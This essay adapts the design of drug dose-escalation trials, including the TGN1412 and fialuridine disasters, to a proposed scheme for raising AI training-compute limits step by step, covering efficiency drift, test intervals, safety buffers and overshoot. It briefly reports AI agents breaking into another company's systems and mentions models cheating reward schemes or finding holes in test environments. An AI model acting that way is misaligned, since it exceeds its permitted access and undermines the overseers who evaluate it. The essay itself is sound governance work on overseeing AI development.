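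Statisticians face a similar problem in trials that combine two drugs. Raising the dose of either drug alone should not reduce toxicity, but nobody can say in advance whether a high dose of A with a low dose of B is more toxic than the reverse. The combinations therefore have only a partial order. The same is true of combinations of training compute, training methods and inference compute. With the same methods, a run of 3×10²⁶ FLOP probably gives a more capable model than a run of 10²⁶. If the smaller run uses better methods, the order is unknown until someone tests both models. The GPT-5 case does not contradict monotonicity for fixed methods, but a rule that counts only FLOP cannot detect when the methods have changed.

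(Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, because developers could not go on expanding post-training so quickly for more than about another year.)

### A cap that rises by itself

Better algorithms would make a run of the old size stronger after a halt, and they also loosen a cap that stays fixed. Suppose the parties hold the limit at 10²⁶ FLOP for two years while efficiency triples each year. At the end, a developer at the limit can train a model that would have needed

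10²⁶ × 3 × 3 = 9×10²⁶ FLOP

with the methods in use when the limit began. If the scheme normally moves in threefold steps, that is two full steps, and no one has passed a gate.

The most familiar estimate is a factor of three per year. It comes from a 2024 paper, also led by Ho, that used data from 2012 to 2023 and covered only the first stage of training. Most newer estimates that include later stages are higher.

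| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Stated range | What 10²⁶ FLOP is worth after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 paper | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 9×10²⁶ |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6× | 1× to 50× | 3.6×10²⁷ |
| Epoch AI, author's best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× | 10²⁸ |
| MIRI, author's overall expectation | 20× | 2× to 200× | 4×10²⁸ |

The last row comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). In its data, the compute needed to reach an already existing level of capability fell by a factor of 16 a year by one way of averaging and about 60 by another. This catch-up progress can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers can learn from the leader's model, either by training on text it generates or by distilling it, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. The highest figures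 therefore apply best to developers trying to match a model built before the halt.

Commenters also disputed the method. The rate ranged from about 2 times a year at one capability level to about 30,000 at another, and one critic thought this spread showed that the method was unreliable. The author reran the analysis without two models that the critic suspected were driving the result, and got rates of 44 and 16. The critic accepted that these models were not the main cause, but still thought the results were too sensitive to small choices. The critic also agreed that 3 times a year was too low for catch-up.

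The estimates in the table are not fully independent either, since they draw on overlapping data and Epoch AI researchers worked on several of them. As a partial cross-check, Mertens and colleagues found that improvements shared across the industry amounted to a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5 times a year, not counting any single developer's own advances. A designer could reasonably plan for a range of 3 to 10 and treat 3 as the optimistic end.

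A halt might slow the drift. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the biggest improvements help mainly in large runs. Over roughly a decade, better algorithms may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only 20 for a tiny run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, against about 3,360 at frontier scale. If so, some of the measured algorithmic progress came from ever larger runs, and a cap would remove that effect. Methods invented during the halt could also have their full effect only when the limit rises, so that the first threefold step would raise effective compute more than threefold. The evidence is thin, because the experiments stopped at around 10¹⁸ FLOP and the researchers extrapolated the rest. Better training data, which Epoch AI thinks accounts for much of the recent progress, might not depend on scale in the same way.

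To hold effective compute steady, the parties would have to lower the cap as efficiency improved. If efficiency tripled every year, a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to about 1.1×10²⁵ after two years. Hardware also gets about 1.3 times cheaper each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Together the two trends cut the cost of a given capability by a factor of almost four each year, so inspectors would have to watch more and more computers, including those of organisations that could not have afforded a frontier run when the scheme began.

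### Rising is not the same as rising smoothly

Monotonicity means only that capability doesn't fall as compute increases. A capability that is absent up to 2×10²⁶ FLOP and fully present above that is monotone, but tests that find nothing at 10²⁶ FLOP would give no warning that it will be present at 3×10²⁶. Results at one scale are evidence about the next only if capability also rises smoothly enough to predict.

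Researchers disagree about how often test scores improve predictably with scale. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the rest, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend. The pattern could also depend on the experimental set-up. One test of common sense gave a clean trend in one group's experiments and an up-and-down curve in another's.

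Better forecasting methods reduce the error. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to extend the scores of earlier models. Its predictions on 66 tasks were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve. That average is useful for planning a product but of little use for safety, because a method can be accurate on 65 tasks and miss an important sudden jump on the other.

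The most reassuring result seems to come from Zhang and colleagues, who estimated a ceiling for each level of compute that 98 percent of models should fall below, then checked it against models released later. On four of six tests, the share below the ceiling stayed within two percentage points of the target. But a share two points below the target means that 4 percent of models exceeded the ceiling, twice as many as expected. They also made these checks only at levels of compute that the earlier models had already reached. The result shows that a ceiling can hold for a few months at those levels, but a gate needs a forecast for a level that nobody has tried.

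Mathematics was the main exception. In data from 2022 to 2026, the estimated best score on a set of hard problems rose from 3 percent to 94 percent among models of the same size, 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). However, developers may have trained the later models for longer.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) recounts how some sudden jumps in performance come from the way researchers score tasks. If a model must get all ten steps of a task right, raising its success rate on each step from 70 to 90 percent raises its success rate on the whole task from about 3 to 35 percent. Scoring each step separately would show gradual progress and give some warning, but it would not make the jump harmless, because an attacker who needs all ten steps would still succeed far more often.

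None of this evidence shows how smoothly dangerous abilities rise with compute. The six tests that Zhang and colleagues used cover knowledge, reasoning, maths and following instructions. Someone would have to repeat the study with tests of whether models can help with weapons or evade human control, and smaller models may score so near zero on such tests that there is no trend to extend to larger ones.

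### What to measure besides FLOP

The parties should first agree on which compute to count. Figures for training compute often cover only the final run of the released model. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training compute. A scheme that ignored the larger model's compute would record a very small dose for DistilBERT. The count should therefore include post-training and a share of the compute used to train any teacher model.

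The parties also need to track efficiency. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests adjusting the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. Doctors similarly adjust the dose of a drug with a narrow safety margin after measuring its level in the blood. A regulator could test efficiency directly by asking developers, every few months, for the smallest training run that reaches a fixed score. Developers would have a reason to hide their best methods, so inspectors would need access to the training code as well as the results.

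Loss can help a developer check its own training runs, much as blood tests help in a drug trial, but a regulator can't easily use it to compare companies. When the training data stay the same, models with equal loss have similar capabilities even if their size or design differs, according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026). Developers use different data, however, and Lourie and colleagues found that changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which of two training sets looked better.

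Evaluators therefore have to measure dangerous capabilities directly, with reasoning switched on, good tools and plenty of compute for inference. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its thresholds by what a model can do, such as substituting for scarce experts in weapons development. Evaluators should also retest models that have already passed. According to one of the estimates that Epoch AI collected, individual improvements made after the first stage of training have often raised performance by as much as using 5 to 30 times the training compute would, so a model that was safe when it passed may not stay safe.

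Finally, the parties should test whether anyone can predict the next model's scores on the dangerous-capability tests. Before each run, the developer could submit its expected scores, with a range, and evaluators could compare them with the results. Independent monitoring of the overall trend would also help, though it would be noisy. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, a monitor detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38 percent of cases where nothing had changed. The developer's forecasting record is more specific. If the developer could not predict its 10²⁶ model's scores from its smaller runs, the parties have little reason to rely on its forecast for 3×10²⁶.

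## Choosing the starting level and the size of each step

A compute scheme needs a starting level and a step size before its first gate. In drug trials, both choices involve a trade-off between the risk of harming patients and spending months on doses that have no effect.

### From animal studies to the first human dose

For most drugs, the starting dose comes from animals. Toxicologists give rising doses to at least two species and look for the highest dose with no harmful effect, the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL). They then convert it to a human-equivalent dose. Small animals usually tolerate more drug per kilogram than large ones, so the toxicologists divide the dose per kilogram by about 12 for a mouse, 6 for a rat or 3 for a monkey. Finally they divide by a safety factor, normally at least 10, in case people are more sensitive than the animals were:

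starting dose = NOAEL / (species factor × safety factor)

If rats tolerate 60 milligrams per kilogram, the human-equivalent dose is about 10 and the starting dose is about 1. Cancer trials often start higher, at a tenth of the dose that severely harms one rodent in ten.

The other method is based on the drug's intended effect. Pharmacologists work out, largely from experiments on human cells, how much of the drug would bind to its target, and they choose the dose at which the first small effect, harmful or not, should appear. They call this dose the minimum anticipated biological effect level (MABEL). For a drug that acts powerfully on the immune system, the MABEL can be far below the dose that animals tolerate, and a 2006 trial in London showed how much this difference can matter.

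### The TGN1412 trial

TeGenero, a small German company, made the antibody TGN1412 in the hope of treating leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis. T cells, a type of white blood cell, normally need two signals to become active, but TGN1412 could activate them through a single receptor, CD28.

Monkeys had tolerated TeGenero's drug TGN1412 at 50 milligrams per kilogram. Dividing by 3.1 to adjust for the difference between monkeys and humans gave a human-equivalent dose of about 16 milligrams per kilogram, and the usual safety factor of 10 reduced that to 1.6. TeGenero started at 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, about 1/160 of the human-equivalent dose, which was cautious by the standards of the time.

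The trial began on 13 March 2006 at a private research unit in Northwick Park Hospital. Of the eight healthy men who took part, six received the drug and two a placebo. Staff started the infusions about ten minutes apart. Within about an hour and a half, the six men on the drug were having a cytokine storm, in which immune cells release large amounts of chemical signals and the body attacks itself. All six had multiorgan failure, according to Day (2006), in *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*. They survived, though one man lost his toes and parts of his fingers, and the Royal Statistical Society's report on the trial, RSS (2007), notes that some suffered long-term consequences.

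Eight infusions at ten-minute intervals take only 70 minutes to start, so most or all of the men had received their dose before anyone could learn from what happened to the first. With a gap of even a few hours, the drug would probably have injured one person instead of six.

The British government asked a group of experts led by Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, to investigate. They found no evidence of any cause other than the drug hitting its intended target, according to Science|Business' *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe*. They also concluded that TeGenero's animal and laboratory studies had met the regulatory requirements but failed to predict a safe dose, as Science|Business' *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial* reported.

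A MABEL calculation would have given a very different start. The share of receptors that a drug occupies is roughly:

occupancy = C / (C + K)

Here C is the concentration of the drug and K is the concentration at which it occupies half the receptors. For TGN1412, K was about 1.9 nanomoles per litre, and a dose of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram gives a blood plasma concentration of about 19 nanomoles per litre. The first dose therefore occupied around 19 / 20.9, or 91 percent, of the receptors it could reach. Starting at 10 percent occupancy, a common choice for drugs that activate the immune system, would have required a concentration of K/9, or 0.21 nanomoles per litre, which corresponds to a dose of about 0.001 milligrams per kilogram. TeGenero's dose was about 90 times too high by this method, although it had looked very safe by the other method.

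Tests in monkeys could not have revealed the danger at any dose. In 2010 Eastwood and colleagues, at the UK's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control, found that the T cells responsible for the cytokine storm carry CD28 in people but not in the monkeys TeGenero had used. Researchers at the same institute had already recreated the reaction in human cells, but it took a team of 20 about six months, according to Science|Business.

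Duff's group made 22 recommendations. Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials* reported that the interim version recommended that staff in similar trials give the first dose to only one person and wait long enough for a reaction to develop before dosing anyone else. The group also suggested that some trials might use patients instead of healthy volunteers. According to PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* (2006), the final version's main points included a conservative approach to dosing, more sharing of information and independent expertise for regulators.

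The European Medicines Agency (EMA) followed in 2007 with a guideline on first trials in people. For high-risk drugs, the EMA recommended the MABEL and told companies to use the lowest starting dose when different methods gave different results. It also called for a period of observation between the first person in a cohort and the next. In January 2016 a volunteer died in a trial of another drug in Rennes, France, where staff had given others their next dose the morning after he went into hospital. The EMA revised its guideline in 2017, adding more on how to raise doses and when to stop. TGN1412 eventually returned to trials under a new name, starting at about a thousandth of the 2006 dose, and the volunteers had no cytokine storm.

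### What takes the place of animal data

After a halt, the parties to a compute scheme have some evidence about the scales developers reached before it. The largest run without a stopping event is a natural counterpart to the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL). It is better evidence than a monkey study provides for a first human dose, because the earlier model and the next one are the same kind of system. The fimepinostat investigators similarly started children a little below the equivalent adult dose.

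The parties could therefore resume at about the old scale, as long as they measure it in effective compute. "No stopping event" should mean that evaluators tested the model thoroughly and people then used it for some time, because the parties will have learned very little from a model that a company finished a week before the halt.

The starting level should also depend on which company did the earlier run. Suppose company A has trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and company B has never gone beyond 10²⁵. If both may restart at 10²⁶, company B takes a tenfold step with its own data and methods, based only on company A's result. No drug regulator would let a company start trials of its drug at 100 milligrams just because patients had tolerated that dose of a competitor's drug. But if every developer has to build on its own largest run, the companies that were ahead before the halt stay ahead, and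 the others will see the scheme as a cartel. A compromise would be to let company B start at 10²⁶ if it gives inspectors enough detail to confirm that its methods resemble company A's.

Small models are the closest counterpart to laboratory animals, and OpenAI recently used them this way. In July its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and soon afterwards there were signs that its next model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company first wanted to run smaller-scale training and evaluations to see how the models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that a model acts as its developer intends. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August,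 ten days after that announcement. Four days later, its *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity.

This is a case of small runs informing a decision about a large one. But OpenAI did not say which small-scale results would be good enough, or how much larger the held run was. Toxicologists, by contrast, have a formula for calculating the human dose from animal results. The formula failed for TGN1412, but outsiders could see afterwards which assumption had been wrong.

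Small models also have the monkeys' weakness, because they may lack the ability through which a large model would do harm. A small run can show whether a reward scheme encourages cheating, or whether a secure test environment has holes that a weak model can find, but not what a larger model will do with abilities the small one lacks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. After an incident, developers could at least follow the example of the researchers who recreated the TGN1412 reaction in human cells, and look for the smallest test that reproduces the failure before training anything larger.

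Which of the two starting methods a developer uses should depend on how new its training method is. If it resumes with familiar methods, the largest scale already observed is a reasonable starting point. If it uses a new kind of training, that record provides little evidence, and the developer should start at the scale where it expects the first measurable effect on dangerous tasks. Hillebrandt similarly suggests that a developer with a new algorithm should pause and test at 10¹⁹ FLOP. If the parties disagree about which case applies, the EMA's rule of taking the lowest estimate would settle it.

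Dosing one volunteer first is perhaps the lesson from the TGN1412 trial that applies most directly to compute. When the limit rises to 3×10²⁶ FLOP, several companies will want to start a run of that size at once. If the new scale is dangerous, there will be several dangerous models before anyone has tested one. The parties could let a single run go first and make the others wait for the results. Every company would want to go first, so they would have to take turns, pay for the privilege, or share the first model's benefits.

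### How investigators size their steps

Once the first patients have tolerated the starting dose, many trials raise it by a fixed series of shrinking percentages called the modified Fibonacci sequence. The first increase is about 100 percent, followed by 67, 50 and 40, and every later one is about 33. A trial that starts at 10 milligrams would go on to 20, 33, 50, 70, 93 and 124. (In the true Fibonacci sequence each number is the sum of the previous two, and the increases settle at about 62 percent. Investigators modified it because they wanted smaller steps at higher doses.)

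The steps shrink because early doses are probably far below the danger point and later ones are probably near it. But they shrink on schedule whether or not that is true. If the right dose is 100 times the starting dose, the trial needs 14 increases, ten of them 33 percent or less. With three patients at each level, more than 40 people take part, most on a dose too weak to help.

*Accelerated Titration Designs for Phase I Clinical Trials in Oncology* (Simon et al., 1997) proposes using patients' reactions to decide when to slow the escalation. In one version, investigators treat a single patient at each level and roughly double the dose each time. When one patient has a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT), or two have moderate side effects, they switch to groups of three and increases of 40 percent. Patients who tolerated their last dose may also move up to a higher one.

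Simon and colleagues compared the designs by fitting a model to data from 20 completed trials and simulating new ones. The version with doubling needed about 21 patients on average, compared with 40 for a conventional trial with 40 percent steps. The number of patients who had nothing worse than mild side effects, and so probably received too little of the drug, fell from 23 to 4. However, the number with Grade 4 side effects rose from 1.9 per trial to 4.3, or from about 5 percent of patients to 21 percent.

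A compute scheme could also take large steps until the first mild warning sign and small ones afterwards. This only works if warnings come in degrees. A rise from 0 to 15 percent on a set of hacking tasks would give developers a reason to slow down, whereas a pass-or-fail test would give them none until it was too late. An equivalent rise in severe outcomes would be more worrying in AI training than in cancer trials, though, because doctors can treat most Grade 4 reactions.

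Trials also usually forbid investigators to skip a level. The rule matters most with designs such as the continual reassessment method (CRM), where a few good early results can raise the recommended dose by several levels. Under the rule, the dose still rises only one level at a time. In a compute scheme, the pressure to skip would come from developers with confident forecasts. A company that accurately predicted its 10²⁶ FLOP model's scores may ask, with some justification, to go straight to 10²⁷. But its forecast is least reliable beyond the range of its data. Skipping can also happen unnoticed. A developer that triples its FLOP and adopts methods three times as efficient has increased its effective compute ninefold, which is two threefold levels at once.

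The parties could define a large jump as any run above a fixed multiple of the largest run known to be safe, rather than listing every level in advance. If that run used 10²⁶ FLOP and the multiple is 3, any run above 3×10²⁶ FLOP is too large until a model between the two has passed. The limit then rises only when there is new evidence, so a developer can't skip ahead without breaking the rule. A developer might try to raise the limit by using a huge amount of compute on a badly designed run that produces a harmless model. The parties can prevent that by measuring the safe run in effective compute, which excludes wasted operations.

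### The intervals that AI companies adopted

Three leading AI companies each once published a compute multiple that set the interval between tests. None of these multiples limited the size of a run, so a company could plan one 100 times larger than its last as long as it stopped to test along the way.

Anthropic (2023) gave the most detailed version in the first edition of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and in the tools around a model. Because a model could pass a danger threshold between tests, Anthropic aimed to make the tests trigger early, with a safety buffer of 6x.

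Let T be the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous. With a sixfold buffer, the tests trigger at T/6. In the worst case, a model is just below T/6 at one test and passes. By the next test it has grown by a factor of four, to just under

4 × T/6 = 0.67T

The test now triggers while the model is still a third below the danger point. Any buffer larger than the interval between tests gives this protection. The remaining margin is a factor of 1.5 (6/4), so training can continue for a while as the evaluators work.

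If a test triggered before the matching safety measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training. If a model turned out to have already passed the danger threshold, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and decide whether to delete them, a kind of provision few Phase I protocols have needed.

The buffer's usefulness depends on how well the company can tell how far a test result is from T, and Anthropic could not do that. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted that in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Its techniques could not confidently predict the buffer, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates, according to the policy's version history in Anthropic (2026). The company thought this posed little risk while capabilities were improving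 fairly smoothly with scale, but that it might need real predictions later. Some of its tests had also left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. If the estimate of 5 to 30 times for improvements made after training is right, a single missing technique could use up most or all of a sixfold buffer.

Other companies chose different multiples. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, and also after any major algorithmic breakthrough. The second condition could catch a model like GPT-5, which became stronger without a larger training run. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) aimed for a test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. None of the three companies published a calculation to justify its multiple. Anthropic said, however, that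 more dangerous levels might call for a test at every doubling, by the same logic as the shrinking steps of a drug trial.

| Company | First published interval | What later versions say |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4× effective compute, or 3 months | The 2024 version kept 4× as one trigger and lengthened the time to 6 months. The change notes for 2026 mention no multiple. |
| OpenAI | More than 2×, or a major breakthrough | The 2025 version ties tests mainly to deployments. |
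| Google DeepMind | 6×, or 3 months of fine-tuning progress | The 2025 version promises regular tests without a multiple. |

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around published safety goals and regular reports on the risk from its models. Its August Risk Report lists the changes to the policy since the previous report. These concern the thresholds for automated AI research and new biological or chemical weapons, the dates the reports cover, what the company may redact, and who reviews the reports, but not testing intervals.

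OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires tests before the company deploys any frontier model, and for internal agents that are a large advance on earlier ones. It adds a test during development if forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release. The framework also notes that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before, which makes a compute multiple a weaker trigger for testing. Its companion, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European law, also places the main round of tests before deployment.

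Since the summer, OpenAI has added checks during training. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, though the company is still writing the framework for this. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), also from OpenAI, describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it is released to the public. These reviews depend on what a developer wants to do with a model and don't limit how much larger the next one may be, although they may well be stricter than a test at every doubling. The parties to a compute scheme would therefore have to set the step size themselves.

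### How far a step can overshoot

Suppose evaluators have cleared a model trained with effective compute L, and the next run is k times larger. Let D be the level at which escalation should have ended. If D lies between L and kL, the next model passes it, and the overshoot is

overshoot = kL / D

The overshoot ranges from just over 1 in the best case, when the danger point D is just below kL, to almost k in the worst case, when D is just above L.

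Nobody knows where in the step D lies. A simple assumption is that it is equally likely to be anywhere in the step on a logarithmic scale, so that a danger point between 1 and 2 times L is as likely as one between 2 and 4 times L. The logarithm of the overshoot is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and log k, so the median overshoot is √k. This is a factor of 2 for a fourfold step and about 2.4 for a sixfold step.

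Suppose the parties want to raise effective compute 100-fold. Doubling it at each step would take seven steps, since 2⁶ is 64 and 2⁷ is 128. The table repeats the calculation for other step sizes. Total compute is in multiples of the starting run and assumes that the developer trains a new model from scratch at each step and that the last run is exactly 100 times the starting one. The time assumes six months per step, which is a guess based on how often companies carry out frontier runs.

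| Step size | Steps to 100× | Largest overshoot | Typical overshoot | Total compute | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 7 | 2× | 1.4× | 226 | 3.5 years |
| 3× | 5 | 3× | 1.7× | 220 | 2.5 years |
| 4× | 4 | 4× | 2× | 184 | 2 years |
| 6× | 3 | 6× | 2.4× | 142 | 1.5 years |
| Modified Fibonacci | 14 | 2× at first, later 1.33× | 1.15× on the later steps | 457 | 7 years |

It is hard to translate a doubling of compute into a level of danger. Mertens and colleagues' estimate suggests that the gain on a broad knowledge test would be modest, but a dangerous ability could improve much faster or barely at all. The overshoot figures are useful for comparing step sizes, but they can't show that any particular step is safe.

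They also assume that evaluators notice the stopping event at the first gate after D. If evaluators miss it once, the parties take another full step and the overshoot can reach k², which is a factor of 4 with doublings and 36 with sixfold steps. Small steps are therefore most valuable when the tests are likely to miss the event.

If there is a buffer, Anthropic's numbers imply that the test should trigger somewhere between T/6 and 4T/6, so escalation typically ends at about T/3. The company would avoid any overshoot, but it would stop at about a third of the compute it could safely have used. Drug trials can't avoid overshoot this way, because investigators find the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) partly by exceeding it and seeing patients react. The parties to a compute scheme have good reason to accept the unused compute to avoid overshoot.

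### What each gate costs

Adding gates reduces overshoot, but each one helps less than the last. If the parties divide a 100-fold rise into n equal steps, the typical overshoot is the square root of the step size, or 100^(1/(2n)). That is a factor of 10 with one step, 3.2 with two, and 1.8 with four. Going from seven steps to fourteen lowers it only from 1.39 to 1.18, and the seven extra gates, at six months each, would add three and a half years.

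Those years delay whatever good the larger models would do and give companies or countries outside the scheme more time to overtake the ones inside it. The developer also has to pay for models it doesn't want. With the modified Fibonacci sequence, it would use more than four times as much compute as it would by going straight to the final run. It could save nearly all of the extra compute by pausing one long run at each gate and continuing after the tests, much as Simon and colleagues let patients move up to a higher dose. But evaluators would be testing half-finished models. Anthropic warned in 2023 that such a model may not yet have had all its fine-tuning, and that its performance may not rise steadily with compute mid-run, so a clean result is weaker evidence of safety.

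Very small steps are also difficult to use because efficiency gains raise effective compute even when the FLOP limit stays the same. If efficiency triples each year, it improves by a factor of 1.7 in six months, which is more than a step of 33 percent. To keep the increase in effective compute to 33 percent over that period, the parties would have to set the new FLOP limit 23 percent below the previous one. That might be the right decision, but few developers would see a lower limit as permission to scale up.

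Those calculations point to three- or fourfold steps, approximately, until a warning sign appears, and smaller steps after that. Suppose the parties take fourfold steps and evaluators see the first mild warning at 16 times the starting level. The parties then at most double the level each time, going to 32, 64 and finally 100. This takes five steps, only one more than fourfold steps throughout, and no step after the warning can overshoot by more than a factor of 2 unless evaluators miss the stopping event. This schedule alone would not ensure that the total risk is acceptable, since every new model is another chance of serious harm. It also depends on a mild warning appearing before the danger does, and the six men who took TGN1412 had no such warning.

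## Defining the event that stops escalation and the time to watch for it

Before a dose-escalation trial begins, investigators have to decide which events will count against raising the dose and how long they will watch for them. When six men became critically ill in the TGN1412 trial, the need to stop was obvious without a written definition. Most trials depend on less obvious events, such as a low platelet count in a patient whose cancer also lowers platelets.

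### How a protocol defines a DLT

A protocol normally defines a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) by its severity, likely cause and timing. Investigators grade severity using the National Cancer Institute's *Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE)* (2025), whose grades often have measurable boundaries. For example, a platelet count between 10,000 and 50,000 per cubic millimetre is Grade 3, and anything lower is Grade 4. The institute leaves the choice of which grades are dose-limiting to each protocol, as its *Common Toxicity Criteria Manual* (1999) explained for an earlier version of the scale.

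An adverse event on this scale may be unrelated to the drug, so doctors judge the cause separately. The National Cancer Institute (2011) provides a second scale for this, on which a link to the drug can be unlikely, possible, probable or definite.

The trial reported in *Carboplatin, gemcitabine, and mifepristone for advanced breast and recurrent/persistent epithelial ovarian cancer* used a fairly typical definition of a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT). The investigators counted any side effect of Grade 3 or above that occurred in the first treatment cycle, was at least possibly related to the drugs and did not resolve within 72 hours. Exceptions included Grade 3 anaemia and Grade 3 loss of platelets without bleeding. The investigators also counted any toxicity that made them reduce, skip or delay a dose in that cycle. Without this rule, a doctor could avoid recording a DLT by reducing or withholding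 the drug before the side effect became severe.

### What a loose definition can do

Researchers disagree about which side effects and grades should count as dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs), according to *Health-related quality of life as an endpoint in oncology phase I trials*, and small differences in wording can change a trial's result. *Phase I clinical study of oral olaparib in pediatric patients* counts an event only if the investigators think it highly probable that the drug caused it. Suppose 30 percent of patients at some dose have a severe reaction that the drug might have caused, and doctors are confident about the cause in half of those cases. If a possible link is enough, the chance that three patients have no DLT is 34 percent (0.7³). If the link has to be highly probable, the chance is 61 percent (0.85³), so a trial using the stricter standard is almost twice as likely to raise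 the dose after three patients, even though the drug and the reactions are the same.

*A phase I study of lenalidomide plus chemotherapy with idarubicin and cytarabine* acknowledges that leukaemia is so aggressive that it can be hard to tell which problems come from the drugs. The study counted infections as dose-limiting only if they were worse or lasted longer than doctors would expect with ordinary treatment.

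Some protocols also have a catch-all. In *Phase 1 trial of olaratumab monotherapy and in combination with chemotherapy*, a DLT could be any other significant toxicity that the lead investigator and the sponsor considered dose-limiting. This helps because no list covers every possible harm, but it depends on the sponsoring company being willing to count an event against its own drug.

Investigators can also change the definition after the trial has started. *Phase I study of vemurafenib in children* first counted any drug-related Grade 3 or 4 side effect outside the blood. It later excluded rash, diarrhoea, infection, fever and sensitivity to light if these eased within seven days of treatment, because the manufacturer's other trials had shown that doctors could manage them. The reason was sensible, but a company could give the same one to explain away a bad result. A compute scheme could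 allow such changes only on evidence from outside the current run, and only for future events.

### Why the first cycle is often too short

Trials usually count only the dose-limiting toxicities that occur in the first treatment cycle, which is often 28 days. In *Alternative Designs for Dose-Finding Trials*, LoRusso attributes this short window to time constraints. It worked well enough for chemotherapy, which tends to cause severe side effects early, but drugs that act on the immune system can cause them later. *Design considerations for early-phase clinical trials of immune-oncology agents* reports that among 576 melanoma patients on one such drug, nivolumab, the median time to a side effect ranged from 5 weeks for skin problems to 15 weeks for kidney problems.

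How much a short window misses depends on the drug. LoRusso cites data on 352 trial enrolments for immune drugs, in which 5.7 percent of patients had an event that would have been a DLT if it had come sooner. Yin, Mander and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*, cite a much worse case, trials of the cancer drug bortezomib in which 54 percent of the DLTs came after the first cycle. If half of patients at some dose eventually had a DLT and the timing was the same, the rate in the first cycle would be only 23 percent, which many cancer trials would accept.

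### The fialuridine trial

The best-known case of delayed toxicity is fialuridine, an antiviral drug that researchers hoped would treat chronic hepatitis B. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995), it was the most potent drug yet tested against the virus. In one early trial, 24 patients took it for 28 days, and none had side effects severe enough to change the dose. By the formula for clean results, that put the rate of severe reactions during a four-week course below about 12 percent. The trial gave no information about longer courses, and BioWorld reported that nobody in the earlier trials had taken the drug for more than four weeks at a time.

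The virus tended to return after treatment, so in 1993 researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) tried a longer course. They randomly assigned 15 patients to one of two daily doses for a planned 24 weeks and examined them every week or two (McKenzie, Fried and colleagues, 1995, *Hepatic Failure and Lactic Acidosis Due to Fialuridine (FIAU)*). The planned length of treatment had gone up sixfold in a single step, although this was not a dose-escalation trial.

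For eight weeks the side effects were mild, and the virus nearly disappeared from many patients' blood. The side effects then grew worse, and the doctors lowered the dose for some patients and stopped it for others. In the thirteenth week one patient was hospitalized with a failing liver, 17 days after his last dose. The investigators halted the trial the next day and told all the patients to stop taking the drug. Six more patients still developed severe liver damage. Of the seven, five died and two survived after liver transplants.

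Doctors look for liver damage by measuring enzymes that leak from liver cells into the blood. But in hepatitis B, a rise can also mean that the immune system is clearing the virus. In the earlier trials, several patients' enzymes rose, and the investigators took this as a sign that the drug was working. In the 1993 trial, the enzymes changed very little while the patients' livers failed.

A 59-year-old man in the 28-day trial had died four months after his last dose, following gallbladder surgery. The investigators discussed the case at length and attributed his death to causes other than the drug, but they told later patients about it. The Institute of Medicine now considers it the first certain death from fialuridine, and credits the investigators' suspicions about the case for how quickly they stopped the 1993 trial.

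An NIH panel concluded that the deaths were unforeseeable, while the FDA blamed the researchers' misplaced optimism, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). An FDA task force wanted analysts to assume that the drug had caused every adverse event, even in former patients. The Institute of Medicine strongly opposed this assumption because it ignored other information that might be important. The Institute also calculated that two of the FDA's proposed safeguards, six months of follow-up and a comparison of actual with expected deaths, would probably not have prevented the 1993 trial.

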